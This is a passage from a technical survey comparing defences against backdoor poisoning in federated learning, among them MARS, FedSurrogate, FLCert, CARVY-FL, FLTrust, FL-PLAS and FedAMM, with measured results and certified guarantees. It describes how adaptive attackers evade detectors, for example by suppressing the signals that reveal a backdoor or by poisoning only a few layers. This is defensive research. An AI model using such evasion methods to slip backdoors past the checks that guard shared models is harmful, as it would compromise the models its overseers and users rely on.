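In another test, 90 clients had similar data and took part in every round. One honest client also held 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the model recognised WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the backdoor. The researchers measured fairness as the accuracy on the worst-served client's data divided by the accuracy on the best-served client's data, and this ratio was lower with Krum than without a defence.

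The first test gives stronger evidence of exclusion than the second. Krum applies only one update per round, so even random selection would have picked each of 90 clients less than once on average over the 50 rounds of the second attack.

Overall accuracy barely registers such exclusions: failing on a group that makes up 1 percent of the test data costs at most 1 point.

### Newer attempts to reduce the cost

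**The invariant aggregator** from Wang, Koyejo and colleagues changes a weight only if enough clients agree on the direction. For each weight, the server takes the difference between the number of clients whose updates would raise it and the number whose updates would lower it, then divides by the total number of clients. If 70 of 100 clients would raise a weight and 30 would lower it, the result is 0.4. If the result is above a set threshold, the server changes the weight by the trimmed mean of the updates. Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged.

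This rule stops small groups of attackers, but it also blocks changes that benefit only a small group of honest clients. That may explain why the rule did worse on Twitter posts, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points and the backdoor still worked 30 percent of the time. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that clients share fewer features in text than in images.

**MARS** checks each client's model for signs of a backdoor rather than for similarity to the other models. A backdoor depends on some neurons reacting strongly to a small trigger, so the server calculates how sharply each neuron's output can change when its input changes. The server keeps the top 5 percent of these values in each layer and sorts the clients into two groups by how their values are distributed. It then rejects the group with the higher values, whatever its size. If the two groups are nearly alike, it accepts both, which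 avoids discarding honest clients when there is no attack.

MARS therefore does not need a majority of honest clients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.3 percent with no attackers, 85.1 percent when 20 percent of clients were malicious, and 83.0 percent when 95 percent were. Attack success stayed between 9 and 12 percent, and it was 9 percent even without attackers, so the backdoor had almost no effect.

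An adaptive attack broke this version. The attackers trained their models to keep the values that reveal a backdoor low, and when they did this strongly enough, their values fell below those of honest clients. MARS then rejected nearly all the honest clients and accepted every attacker. The resulting model had 10 percent accuracy and 100 percent attack success, so it apparently gave every input the attacker's label. An operator would have noticed this. Wan and colleagues repaired the defence by having the server accept the larger group. This restored accuracy to about 85 percent, but the repaired version again depends on an honest majority.

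**FedSurrogate** assumes most clients are honest and tries to avoid discarding honest updates. The server finds the five layers where clients' updates differ most in direction and groups clients by their updates to those layers. It trusts the largest group, then uses scores from several rounds to look for attackers inside that group and honest clients outside it. For each client it still considers malicious, the server replaces those five layers with the ones from the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and gives the patched model less weight.

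Abacha and colleagues report that the defence wrongly flagged 5 to 9 percent of honest clients in the main CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 32 percent for FLAME. An attack that poisons only a few layers raised the figure to 16 percent. Two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded less than 3 percent of the time when 20 percent of clients were malicious. However, Abacha and colleagues describe the scores inconsistently. They write that honest clients score high, but their formula rescues clients with low scores.

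**SCRUB-FL** removes the backdoor after training and also assumes an honest majority. During training, each client searches its own data for images that the model processes unusually and trains a small image generator on them. The server averages these generators and, after training, uses the result to produce suspicious images. It then trains the model to give every class the same probability on those images, while also training it on 500 clean images with correct labels to preserve accuracy.

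Attack success stayed near 4 percent on CIFAR-10 at malicious shares of 20, 30 and 40 percent. But the attackers didn't know about the defence, and they trained their generators as instructed. An attacker who can alter its model update could presumably send a useless generator too. Wehbi and colleagues took the 500 clean images from the test set. If they left those images in when they measured accuracy, the CIFAR-10 accuracy could be about 1 point too high.

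The next table compares the four defences with plain averaging under the same attacks. All figures are percentages. The FedSurrogate and SCRUB-FL figures are averaged over three attacks, and the SCRUB-FL figures are also averaged over the three shares of malicious clients.

| Defence and data | Malicious share | Accuracy: plain average → defence | Attack success: plain average → defence | Needs an honest majority? |
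|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant aggregator, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 67.9 → 67.7 | 71.7 → 0.1 | Yes |
| Invariant aggregator, Twitter | 10 | 72.2 → 68.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | Yes |
| MARS, CIFAR-10 (3DFed attack) | 20 | 84.4 → 85.1 | 96.8 → 9.9 | No, but the repaired version does |
| FedSurrogate, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 90.1 → 87.7 | 81.9 → 1.8 | Yes |
| FedSurrogate, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 69.8 → 66.7 | 76.6 → 0.2 | Yes |
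| SCRUB-FL, CIFAR-10 | 20–40 | 81.7 → 77.9 | 98.4 → 4.0 | Yes |
| SCRUB-FL, traffic signs | 20–40 | 96.2 → 91.2 | 99.1 → 3.9 | Yes |

Comparing a defence with plain averaging under attack can understate the accuracy lost, because the attack may already have lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the invariant aggregator's accuracy was only 0.2 points below that of plain averaging under attack, but about 4 points below the 71.8 percent reached without an attack.

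Results for older defences also vary widely between papers. At a malicious share of 20 percent, FLAME lowered accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 in Abacha and colleagues' tests and not at all against one of Wan and colleagues' attacks. In Wehbi and colleagues' tests, averaged over shares of 20 to 40 percent, it lowered accuracy by 25 points and attacks still succeeded 68 percent of the time. Each team compared its own defence with rival defences that it had set up itself, so the rivals may not have performed as well as they could. None of these papers reports how accuracy changed for clients with rare data.

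### Choosing a setting without seeing the backdoor

A server with some clean test data can measure main-task accuracy, but it can't measure attack success without inputs that set off the backdoor. If a stricter defense setting lowers accuracy from 88 to 84 percent, the operator can see the four-point drop but can't tell whether the setting gave any protection. This makes it tempting to choose a setting that is too weak.

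A defence can fail with little change in accuracy. With 35 percent malicious clients, FedSurrogate kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 85 percent and attack success below 2 percent. With 45 percent, accuracy was still 84 to 85 percent, but attack success rose to 75 percent.

Researchers can choose a defense's settings with information that operators lack. Sun and colleagues ran the attack themselves, so they knew that a clipping limit of 3 worked and a limit of 5 did not. They gave no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise. Abacha and colleagues set FedSurrogate's main threshold by counting how many malicious and honest clients it flagged at each of five values, which an operator can't do without already knowing which clients are malicious.

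An operator could plant a test backdoor in a private copy of the system and tighten the defence until the backdoor disappears. But this shows only that the setting stops that attack at that share of malicious clients. Other attacks may need a different setting, as FedBAP did.

Checking accuracy separately for each client would show whether a stricter defence harms clients with rare data. But the server doesn't hold the clients' data, so it would have to rely on their reports, and malicious clients could falsely report drops in accuracy to persuade the operator to weaken the defence.

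## How many attackers can a mathematical guarantee cover?

Some defences have a proof that covers every possible attack, so an operator can judge these defences without seeing the backdoor. On handwritten digits, the best of these proofs guarantees 81 percent accuracy when 10 percent of clients are malicious. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as the malicious share rises, because each model can then learn from only a few clients.

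Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It shows that no set of up to $m$ malicious clients can change the label the system gives to one particular input, such as an image. A breakdown point, by contrast, concerns the model's overall error and can't rule out a backdoor. The certified accuracy at $m$ is the percentage of test inputs that the system labels correctly and whose certificates cover at least $m$ malicious clients. Accuracy on the test set can't fall below this figure if at most $m$ clients are malicious.

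### Letting separate models vote

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, proposed training many global models instead of one, each on a small group of clients, and letting the models vote. A later version, from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, is easier to follow because each client belongs to only one group:

1. The server assigns clients to groups with a hash function, a fixed formula that scatters their user IDs as if at random.
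2. Each group trains its own model. The server fixes all random choices in advance, so a group without attackers always produces the same model.
3. Every model votes on the label of an input, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. The server compares the winner's lead over the runner-up with the number of models that attackers could have touched.

With this grouping, $m$ attackers can affect at most $m$ models. In the worst case, each of these models switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, and each switch reduces the lead by two votes. Suppose 20 models vote on a photo of a stop sign, with 15 votes for "stop", three for "speed limit" and two for "yield". Five attackers could change the result from 15–3 to 10–8, and "stop" would still win. Six could force a 9–9 tie, so the certificate for this photo covers five attackers.

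In the 2021 version, the server draws groups of $k$ clients at random, and the groups overlap. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of models that vote for the winner and the runner-up, the certificate covers $m$ attackers among $n$ clients as long as

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction on the right is the share of possible groups that contain no attackers. Cao and colleagues also proved that certifying more attackers from the same vote shares requires assumptions about how the models learn.

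### Why the groups have to be small

In a large federation with a malicious share $s$, a random group of $k$ clients is free of attackers with probability $(1-s)^k$. Even if all models agree when nobody attacks, the vote is safe only if more than half of them come from groups without attackers. By this formula, at a malicious share of 10 percent, groups of six meet the condition, since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53, but groups of seven don't, since $0.9^7$ is about 0.48.

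Real models also disagree without an attack, which makes the limit stricter. If 80 percent of them vote for the right label and 10 percent for the runner-up, at least 65 percent of the models must be free of attackers. The table gives the largest group size in each case.

| Malicious share | All models agree | 80% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 clients | 42 clients |
| 5% | 13 | 8 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 |
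| 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 1 | none |

At 30 percent, each model can use only one client's data, so the clients no longer train together at all.

How much this matters depends on how much data each client has. Ten hospitals could be split into three groups of three or four, with each group training its own model. If all three models agree when nobody attacks, two of them could still outvote the one trained with a malicious hospital. Each group might have thousands of scans to learn from, whereas six phones with a few dozen photos each would produce a much weaker model.

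A better voting scheme may not avoid this trade-off. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. They proved this for several simplified tasks, and their bound counts poisoned examples, not malicious clients. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to tolerate more attackers is to learn the task from fewer examples. In their experiments on centralised training, better data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) doubled the number of poisoned examples that voting could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on German traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

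### The first certified results

Cao and colleagues tested their 2021 method on handwritten digits with 1,000 clients, using 500 models trained on ten clients each. Certified accuracy was 88 percent when 20 clients (2 percent of the total) were malicious, and fell to zero when 61 were.

The group size and the number of models explain that zero point. With groups of ten, a unanimous vote of all possible models would cover 66 attackers. But the server trained 500 of them, so even if all 500 agree, it can conclude only that at least 96.8 percent of all possible models would agree, at the very strict confidence level that Cao and colleagues used. This lowers the limit to 60 attackers, however good the models are.

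Their second task was to recognise activities such as walking from the smartphone sensor data of 30 people. The server could train a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of clients, so it did not need to estimate. Certified accuracy fell to zero at nine malicious clients, again matching the formula's limit for pairs.

*FLCert* gave a guarantee against 10 percent malicious clients by using smaller groups. It split 1,000 clients into 500 groups, so each model learned from about two clients, or 120 images. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy on digit recognition was 81 percent when the clients had similar data and at most 74 percent when their data differed. Many tasks are harder than digit recognition and can't be learned from 120 images.

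### Guarantees based on noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a single global model. In each round, the server clips the norm of the model's weights and adds random noise to them. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input. The noise hides small differences between a model trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data, so the vote is the same for both.

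The certificate covers only backdoors up to a certain size, measured by how much the attackers changed their training examples. It doesn't cover clients that can send arbitrary updates. The proof also assumes that all attackers strike together in a single round and behave honestly before and after, and that the model's loss is bowl-shaped. The experiments therefore used a simple linear classifier, with 20 or 50 clients, only one of them malicious by default.

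If all clients have equal weight and the attackers behave alike, the largest certified change in the formula is inversely proportional to the malicious share, so raising that share from 1 to 10 percent reduces the certified change to a tenth. Adding more noise increases the certified change but lowers accuracy. When Fang and Chen added enough noise for the certificate to cover their own attack, the backdoor failed, but the model lost a great deal of accuracy.

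CRFL's guarantee assumes a limit on how much a malicious client changes its data. Cao and colleagues object that clients can ignore this limit, so a single malicious one can void the guarantee. In their comparison, which set no limit, CRFL's certified accuracy dropped to zero with one malicious client. CRFL can still weaken a real backdoor, but its certificate doesn't cover attackers who exceed the limit.

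*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a guarantee that covers arbitrary clients. It is based on differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit any single client's influence on the finished model. Apart from a small extra term, one client can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $m$ clients by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.5, this limit is about 1.6 for one attacker and 148 for ten. The guarantee therefore suits a very large federation with a handful of attackers better than one where attackers make up 10 percent of clients. More noise lowers ε and strengthens the guarantee at first, but too much makes predictions so poor that fewer can be certified.

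### CARVY-FL chooses the groups

Random groups work badly when clients hold different classes. *CARVY-FL*, published in August 2026, tested an extreme case with 100 clients of five types. Twenty clients held only 0s and 1s, another 20 only 2s and 3s, and so on. A random group of five includes all five types only about 4 percent of the time, and any given digit is missing from about a third of such groups. Those groups vote wrongly on that digit even without an attack, which removes much of the vote lead the certificate needs.

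CARVY-FL therefore spreads the types across the groups. Every client first trains the same starting model for one pass over its data and sends the update to the server. The server clusters clients with similar updates, then builds each group by taking one client from each cluster. In this test, it formed 20 groups of five, each with examples of all ten digits. The groups then train separately using SCAFFOLD, which corrects for differences between members' data, and the finished models vote.

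With 50 training images per client, certified accuracy on digits was 90.2 percent without attackers. It stayed above 80 percent with up to five malicious clients and above 60 percent with up to nine. Random grouping had 89.7 percent accuracy without attackers, but stayed above 80 percent only with up to two malicious clients and above 60 percent only with up to three.

The next table compares the certified results on digits.

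| Method | Clients per model | Malicious share | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | 10 | 2% | 88% |
| *FLCert*, similar data | about 2 | 10% | 81% |
| *FLCert*, different data | about 2 | 10% | at most 74% |
| *CARVY-FL*, two digits per client | 5 | 5% | above 80% |
| *CARVY-FL*, two digits per client | 5 | 9% | above 60% |

CARVY-FL's guarantee practically ends at 9 percent because ten attackers could affect ten of the 20 models. More groups would raise that limit, but each model would then learn from fewer clients. With 500 images per client, the researchers varied the number of groups and measured the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of attackers, where a larger area is better.

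| Groups | Clients per group | CARVY-FL | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 230 | 221 |
| 10 | 10 | 419 | 335 |
| 20 | 5 | 853 | 413 |
| 25 | 4 | 706 | 372 |
| 50 | 2 | 220 | 245 |

With 25 groups of four, no group can contain all five types, and the guarantee weakens. The test suited the method unusually well because five equally large types divide into 20 complete groups. The researchers tried only one other dataset, Fashion-MNIST, where CARVY-FL again tolerated about twice as many attackers as random grouping. But with 50 or 500 images per client, the server misjudged the types in one run out of ten.

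The grouping step also leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the voting argument holds only if a malicious client affects no group but its own. In CARVY-FL, a false first update could change the clustering and move honest clients to different groups, whose models might then vote differently. The paper acknowledges that attackers can influence which group they join, but its certified figures come from groups formed without attackers. The figures can therefore be relied on only if the attackers take over their clients after the server has fixed the groups. FLCert avoids this problem because a client's group depends only on its user ID.

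### What the guarantees cost

Voting does not have to mean more work for clients than ordinary training. In *FLCert*, each client helps train only one model, and small groups finish in fewer rounds. When each client did the same amount of work as for a single global model, certified accuracy was 73 percent with 10 percent of clients malicious, one percentage point below the best result from longer training. The overlapping groups of 2021 required more work because each client helped train five models on average.

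The larger burden comes when the system is in use, because each prediction requires running every model. For a network with 1.7 million weights, 500 models take up about 3.4 gigabytes. A server can store them and run them in parallel, but a keyboard app on a phone could hardly do so. CARVY-FL needs only 20 models in its tests.

Voting also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. Clients with rare data probably lose the most accuracy here too, because the other models can outvote the few that were trained on their data.

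### What they leave out

A certificate guarantees that attackers can't change the system's answer, but not that the answer is correct. *BackFed* found that some optimised triggers fool a model that has never received a poisoned update. If a trigger fools most of the honest models, the system can certify the wrong label. Cao and colleagues found almost the same certified accuracy with and without a trigger on the test images, but they used simple triggers that don't affect clean models.

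Certified accuracy is also an average over test inputs. When it is 88 percent, the other 12 percent of inputs are either misclassified or not covered by the guarantee, and an attacker can choose a target among them. Edge-case backdoors target unusual inputs on which honest models are likely to disagree, so those inputs have weak certificates or none.

Every certificate also requires that the true number of attackers be at most $m$. The operator can't check this number, and an attacker can raise it past any limit by adding fake clients.

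A backdoor may still fail beyond the certified limit, since the certificate assumes that every model an attacker touches votes as the attacker wants. In *CARVY-FL*'s tests with a real backdoor attack, random grouping did better than CARVY-FL's grouping in some cases once there were ten or 11 attackers. The researchers had placed each attacker in a different CARVY-FL group, so ten attackers reached half the models. The hash function used for random grouping put some attackers in the same group, so the attackers reached only 8.7 groups on average.

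## Can anything work when attackers are the majority?

Several defences have suppressed most backdoors in tests with 90 percent malicious clients. Each relies on something besides how many clients send similar updates, because comparing updates can't reveal which of two equally large groups is honest. Some give the server trusted data, one has clients share less of the model, and others assume that malicious updates follow a recognisable pattern. Nearly all the results come from attacks that don't adapt to the defence, and most of the defences stop working if secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

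### Comparing clients with a trusted update

In *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues have the server collect a small clean dataset and train on it as a client would. Each round then has four steps:

1. The server trains the current global model on its trusted data, which gives it an update of its own, $u_0$.
2. It measures the angle between $u_0$ and each client's update $u_k$. The client's trust score $\tau_k$ is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A negative cosine counts as 0.
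3. It rescales each client's update to the length of $u_0$, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\tau_k=\max\left(0,\frac{u_k\cdot u_0}{\lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{\sum_k \tau_k}\sum_k \tau_k\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\,u_k$$

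Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (0.10, 0). One honest client sends (0.08, −0.06) and gets a score of 0.8. Nine attackers send (−5, 0), which points the opposite way, so they score 0. The server applies only the honest update, even though 90 percent of the clients are malicious.

If the backdoor depends on the second weight, the nine attackers can send (0.06, 0.08) instead. Each scores 0.6, and together they have 87 percent of the influence. The second weight then rises by 0.062, whereas the honest client alone would have lowered it by 0.06. With one such attacker and nine honest clients, it would have fallen by 0.049. The number of attackers therefore matters again once they earn partial trust. In a network with millions of weights, an update can point broadly the same way as the server's and still carry a backdoor.

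### How FLTrust did in tests

FLTrust's developers tested it on six datasets and report that, even when a large share of clients mounted adaptive attacks, the model was as good as one trained by plain averaging without an attack. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLTrust stayed effective with up to around 60 percent malicious clients.

Later tests of FLTrust by other teams disagree widely. Zhang and colleagues gave the server 100 trusted images, and FLTrust stopped most attacks when 90 percent of clients were malicious. Gai, Wang and colleagues (*FedAMM*) and Syros, Suri and colleagues (*DROP*, 2025) compared it with their own defences and found that it failed at much lower shares of malicious clients. The table gives attack success in percent.

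| Test | Data | Malicious share | Plain average | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 35 | 11 |
| Gai and colleagues | MNIST | 70% | 99.9 | 6 |
| Gai and colleagues | MNIST | 80% | 99.9 | 99 |
| Gai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 94 | 82 |
| Syros and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 92 | 99.5 |

Part of the difference comes from the attacks. The attack in the first row was weak even without a defence. In the last row, the attackers poisoned only a few images, all from one class, to make the model classify a plane with a small mark as a horse. Syros and colleagues explain that the resulting updates barely deviate from the expected ones. A malicious client that trains mostly on correct data receives nearly as much trust as an honest one.

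Some of the figures also look unreliable. On Fashion-MNIST, Gai and colleagues report the same accuracy and attack success rate for FLTrust, to two decimal places, at 50 and 70 percent malicious clients, but a much higher attack success rate at 60 percent. This may be a copying error.

### When trusted data differs from the clients' data

FLTrust treats the server's data as a sample of what honest clients hold. If the server has photos of cats and dogs and an honest client has photos of ships, their updates may be almost at right angles, which would put the client's score close to zero. An attacker with photos of cats and dogs and a few poisoned images would score higher. Syros and colleagues note that FLTrust can get worse when the trusted data isn't representative, but they don't measure by how much. The closest measurement comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that FLTrust caught only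 about half of the malicious clients when clients held different data.

The operator also needs a source of trusted data. Jiang and colleagues suggest labelling it by hand or using public datasets, which works for street signs but less well for what people type on their phones. Asking clients for samples gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. It also gives attackers a chance to poison the trusted set, and Gai and colleagues point out that it is hard to be sure collected data is clean.

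Very small trusted sets are another weakness. Jiang and colleagues gave the server 0.01 percent of each dataset, which for MNIST is about seven images, too few to include all ten digits. With 90 percent malicious clients and similar data across clients, accuracy under FLTrust was 26 percent.

### Checking whether clients learned a few known images

Jiang and colleagues designed their proposed defence, FedGuard, to work with a set that small. It is based on membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular example. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, and tampering with a model usually lowers that confidence.

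Before training starts, the server makes 100 copies of each trusted image and trains 100 models on them. Some models imitate honest clients, and others imitate malicious clients using known attacks. The server picks one honest model as a reference. For every other model, it measures how far the model's confidence differs from the reference model's, both across all labels and for the correct label alone. A small classifier then learns to separate honest from malicious models using these two differences.

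During federated training, every client adds the copied images to its own data. The server runs each client's model on the copied images and averages only the models that the classifier labels honest. If the classifier rejects every model, the server keeps the one closest to the reference.

Jiang and colleagues tested 30 clients under seven simultaneous attacks, including a backdoor. When 90 percent of the clients were malicious and the data differed greatly between clients, accuracy was 93 percent on digits, 84 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 87 percent on traffic signs. Plain averaging without any attackers reached 97, 86 and 99 percent. On traffic signs, a simpler check that kept the updates that most reduced the error on the trusted images did almost as well, but it required knowing the number of attackers.

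These results don't include an attack success rate, so they can't show whether a backdoor survived. A smaller test, with seven attackers among eight clients, measured how often the server accepted each attacker. FedGuard accepted none of them in ten rounds, including the one with the backdoor.

If the server rejected all seven attackers every time, the model learned from only one honest client and a few trusted images, so that client could have trained it alone. The 85 percent accuracy is hard to reconcile with the stated data split, a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, because the honest client would normally hold a useful number of images for only one or two of the ten digits.

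No attacker in these tests knew how FedGuard works. An attacker that did could train correctly on the shared images and poison only its other data. Its model would presumably stay confident about the images the server checks.

### Keeping the last layers private

FL-PLAS, from Zhang and colleagues, divides the network into two parts. The early layers, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of features, and the last layers, called the classifier, turn those features into a label. Each client trains both parts, keeps its own classifier, and sends only the feature extractor to the server, which averages the extractors and returns the result. The method requires no trusted data and doesn't try to identify attackers.

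The idea came from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues swapped the extractors and classifiers of two digit-recognition models, one clean and one with a backdoor. With the clean classifier, the backdoor worked no better than chance (10 percent), whichever extractor they used. With the backdoored classifier, it worked every time, even with the clean extractor. In these models, the link between the trigger and the false label was in the last layers.

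The next table gives results with 90 percent malicious clients, in percent. For FL-PLAS, the figures are averages over the honest clients' own models.

| Attack and data | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack: plain average → FL-PLAS | Attack success: plain average → FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, MNIST | 97 | 97 → 94 | 100 → 10 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 79 | 65 → 76 | 35 → 5 |
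| Trigger, CIFAR-100 | 48 | 34 → 47 | 49 → 1 |
| Semantic, CIFAR-10 | 78 | 76 → 77 | 46 → 0.4 |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 79 | 69 → 75 | 84 → 47 |

FL-PLAS nearly eliminated the trigger and semantic backdoors while lowering accuracy by no more than 3 points. It also did better than the other defences in the comparison against edge-case backdoors, but these still worked almost half the time.

### How many layers to share

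Sharing more layers lets clients learn more from one another but passes on more of the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of shared layers in a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, again with 90 percent of clients malicious.

| Layers shared | Accuracy | Attack success on honest clients' models | Attack success on malicious clients' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0 | 11.0 | 45.5 |
| 11 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |
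| 12 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 76.9 |

When clients shared 12 layers and kept only the last one private, the backdoor worked 37 percent of the time on honest clients' models, about as often as under plain averaging. With this network, clients had to keep at least two layers private to get any protection, and an operator can't find the right number for a different network without running a test attack.

Zhang and colleagues report an attack success of zero when all 13 layers are shared. This can't be right, because sharing every layer is ordinary federated averaging, which had an attack success of 35 percent in their main results. The zero also contradicts their statement that attack success rises with the number of shared layers.

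### What FL-PLAS leaves exposed

The server still averages the extractors without checking them. In these tests, malicious clients trained normally on most of their data, so they helped build a useful extractor. If attackers sent random numbers instead, the average would be useless to everyone. A single client could also take control of the average by sending a greatly enlarged update.

An attacker who knows the defence could also attack the extractor. If the shared layers map any image with the trigger to the features of a truck, every honest client's classifier will label it a truck. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such an attack, but their edge-case result shows that private classifiers don't block every backdoor.

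FL-PLAS also doesn't produce a complete global model. A hospital that joins later receives a feature extractor and has to train a classifier on its own labelled scans. A company that wants to send a finished model to customers without labelled data can't use the method. Each classifier learns only from its owner's data, so a hospital that has never seen a disease can't learn to recognise it from the others. Keeping the classifier private hurts accuracy more in small networks, where it is a larger share of the model. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower accuracy on MNIST.

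### Treating similarity as a sign of attack

FedAMM, the defence from Gai and colleagues, uses neither trusted data nor private layers. It relies on an observation about the weights that matter most and least to each client's model. Earlier research had found that honest clients tend to agree on these weights, while malicious clients don't. But Gai and colleagues found that when malicious clients were the majority, their models resembled one another more than the honest clients' models did.

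The server groups similar updates into clusters and gives each client a score for how closely its most and least important weights match those of the other clients and the global model. A high score is suspicious. The server adds up the scores in each cluster and keeps only the cluster with the lowest total. It then clips the updates in that cluster, averages them and adds noise to the layers that have changed least.

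Gai and colleagues tested a defense with 100 clients, 40 of them chosen per round. When 90 percent of clients were malicious, a simple trigger worked 3 percent of the time on MNIST and 5 percent on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 77 percent for plain averaging under the same attack, and training took about 24 hours instead of seven.

These figures depend on the assumption that attackers know nothing about the server's defence. Attackers who knew about it could make their updates less alike, for example by training on different mixtures of data. Against FoolsGold, which also treats similar updates as a sign of attack, the same trigger worked almost every time on MNIST once 40 percent of clients were malicious.

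FedAMM's rule could also fail when attackers are few. Because the server adds up the scores instead of averaging them, a large cluster tends to get a higher total than a small one. This helps when the honest clients are the minority, but with 20 percent malicious clients, the smallest cluster could be the attackers'. FedAMM still kept attack success below 5 percent in that case, and Gai and colleagues' formula alone doesn't explain why.

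### DROP still needs an honest majority

DROP addresses a narrower problem, in which malicious clients are a minority overall but can outnumber honest ones in some rounds by chance. Syros and colleagues tested it with 20 and 40 percent of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the server chose 25 of 50 clients per round. The ten attackers at 20 percent could never be a majority of those chosen, while the 20 attackers at 40 percent were a majority in about 7 percent of rounds.

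The server divides the updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It also keeps a penalty record for each client, similar to AGSD's trust record, which helps in rounds where the smaller cluster is the honest one. It then cleans the model by distillation, in which a new model is trained to match the combined outputs of the accepted clients' models. The training images are artificial, made by a generator from a small set of clean images. Since they don't contain the trigger, the new model should not learn the backdoor.

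Distillation sharply reduced the success of attackers who poisoned very little data. With 20 percent malicious clients and the lightest poisoning, the backdoor worked 91 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 when the server used only clustering and penalties. Adding distillation cut this to 1 percent but lowered accuracy from 87 to 76 percent. In a second set-up with 40 percent malicious clients, attack success was again 1 percent, and accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 86 percent for plain averaging.

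DROP failed on CIFAR-10 even when clients' data were almost alike (a Dirichlet parameter of α = 100). With 20 percent malicious clients, the backdoor worked 81 percent of the time. On handwritten characters, attack success stayed at 5 percent or less down to α = 10 and reached 17 percent at α = 1. Light poisoning is a good way to get past the clustering step, but Syros and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to survive distillation.

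### When the server sees only the sum

FLTrust needs the direction of each client's update, FedGuard runs each client's model, and FedAMM and DROP compare the updates with one another. Secure aggregation hides individual updates and models from the server. In FL-PLAS, the server only averages what clients send, so it needs only the sum.

| Defence | Highest malicious share in these tests | Did its developers test an adaptive attack? | Does it work if the server sees only the sum? |
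|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 90% | Yes | No |
| FedGuard | 90% | No | No |
| FL-PLAS | 90% | No | Yes |
| FedAMM | 90% | No | No |
| DROP | 40% | No | No |

Secure aggregation also makes it harder to limit the size of a client's update. The server can't scale down an update it can't see, so FL-PLAS has no protection against enlarged updates unless clients can prove that theirs are within a limit.

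Researchers have looked for ways to check clients' updates while preserving privacy. Jiang and colleagues cite RFLPA (2024), which combines secure aggregation with a comparison against trusted data. They also describe DiverseFL (2022), in which each client places a few samples of its data in a protected part of the server's hardware, and the server uses them to check that client's updates. This would help honest clients with unusual data, since the server no longer measures all clients against the same dataset. However, a malicious client could presumably submit poisoned samples that match its poisoned update.

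### Whether a few honest clients are enough

Even a filter that removes every malicious update leaves the model with only the honest clients' data. The benefit of training together then depends more on the number of honest clients than on their share. If 90 percent of a million phones are malicious, the remaining 100,000 still hold far more data than any one phone. If nine of ten hospitals are malicious, the honest one would do as well training alone.

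Where the server holds trusted data, federated training also has to produce a better model than the server could train on that data alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, each client held 500 images on average, so the ten honest clients had about 5,000 between them, 50 times as many as the server's 100. Federated training was probably worthwhile there. If the server had held 2,000 trusted images, as in Fenaux and colleagues' combined defence, the honest clients would have had only two and a half times as many.

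Zhang and colleagues didn't compare FL-PLAS with clients that train entirely on their own, although such clients would be safe from every backdoor in the federation. Their results therefore don't measure how much an honest client gains by sharing its extractor with 90 attackers. Some of the gain may have come from the attackers, since they also trained on correct data.

In Gai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under FedAMM fell only from 73.6 to 72.0 percent as the malicious share rose from 20 to 90 percent, although the number of honest clients fell from 80 to ten. This is possibly because FedAMM accepts a single cluster per round and so used few of the honest clients even when there were many. Plain averaging reached 79.7 percent accuracy at the 20 percent share, so preparing for a malicious majority may lower accuracy by about 6 points in the more likely case that most clients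 are honest.
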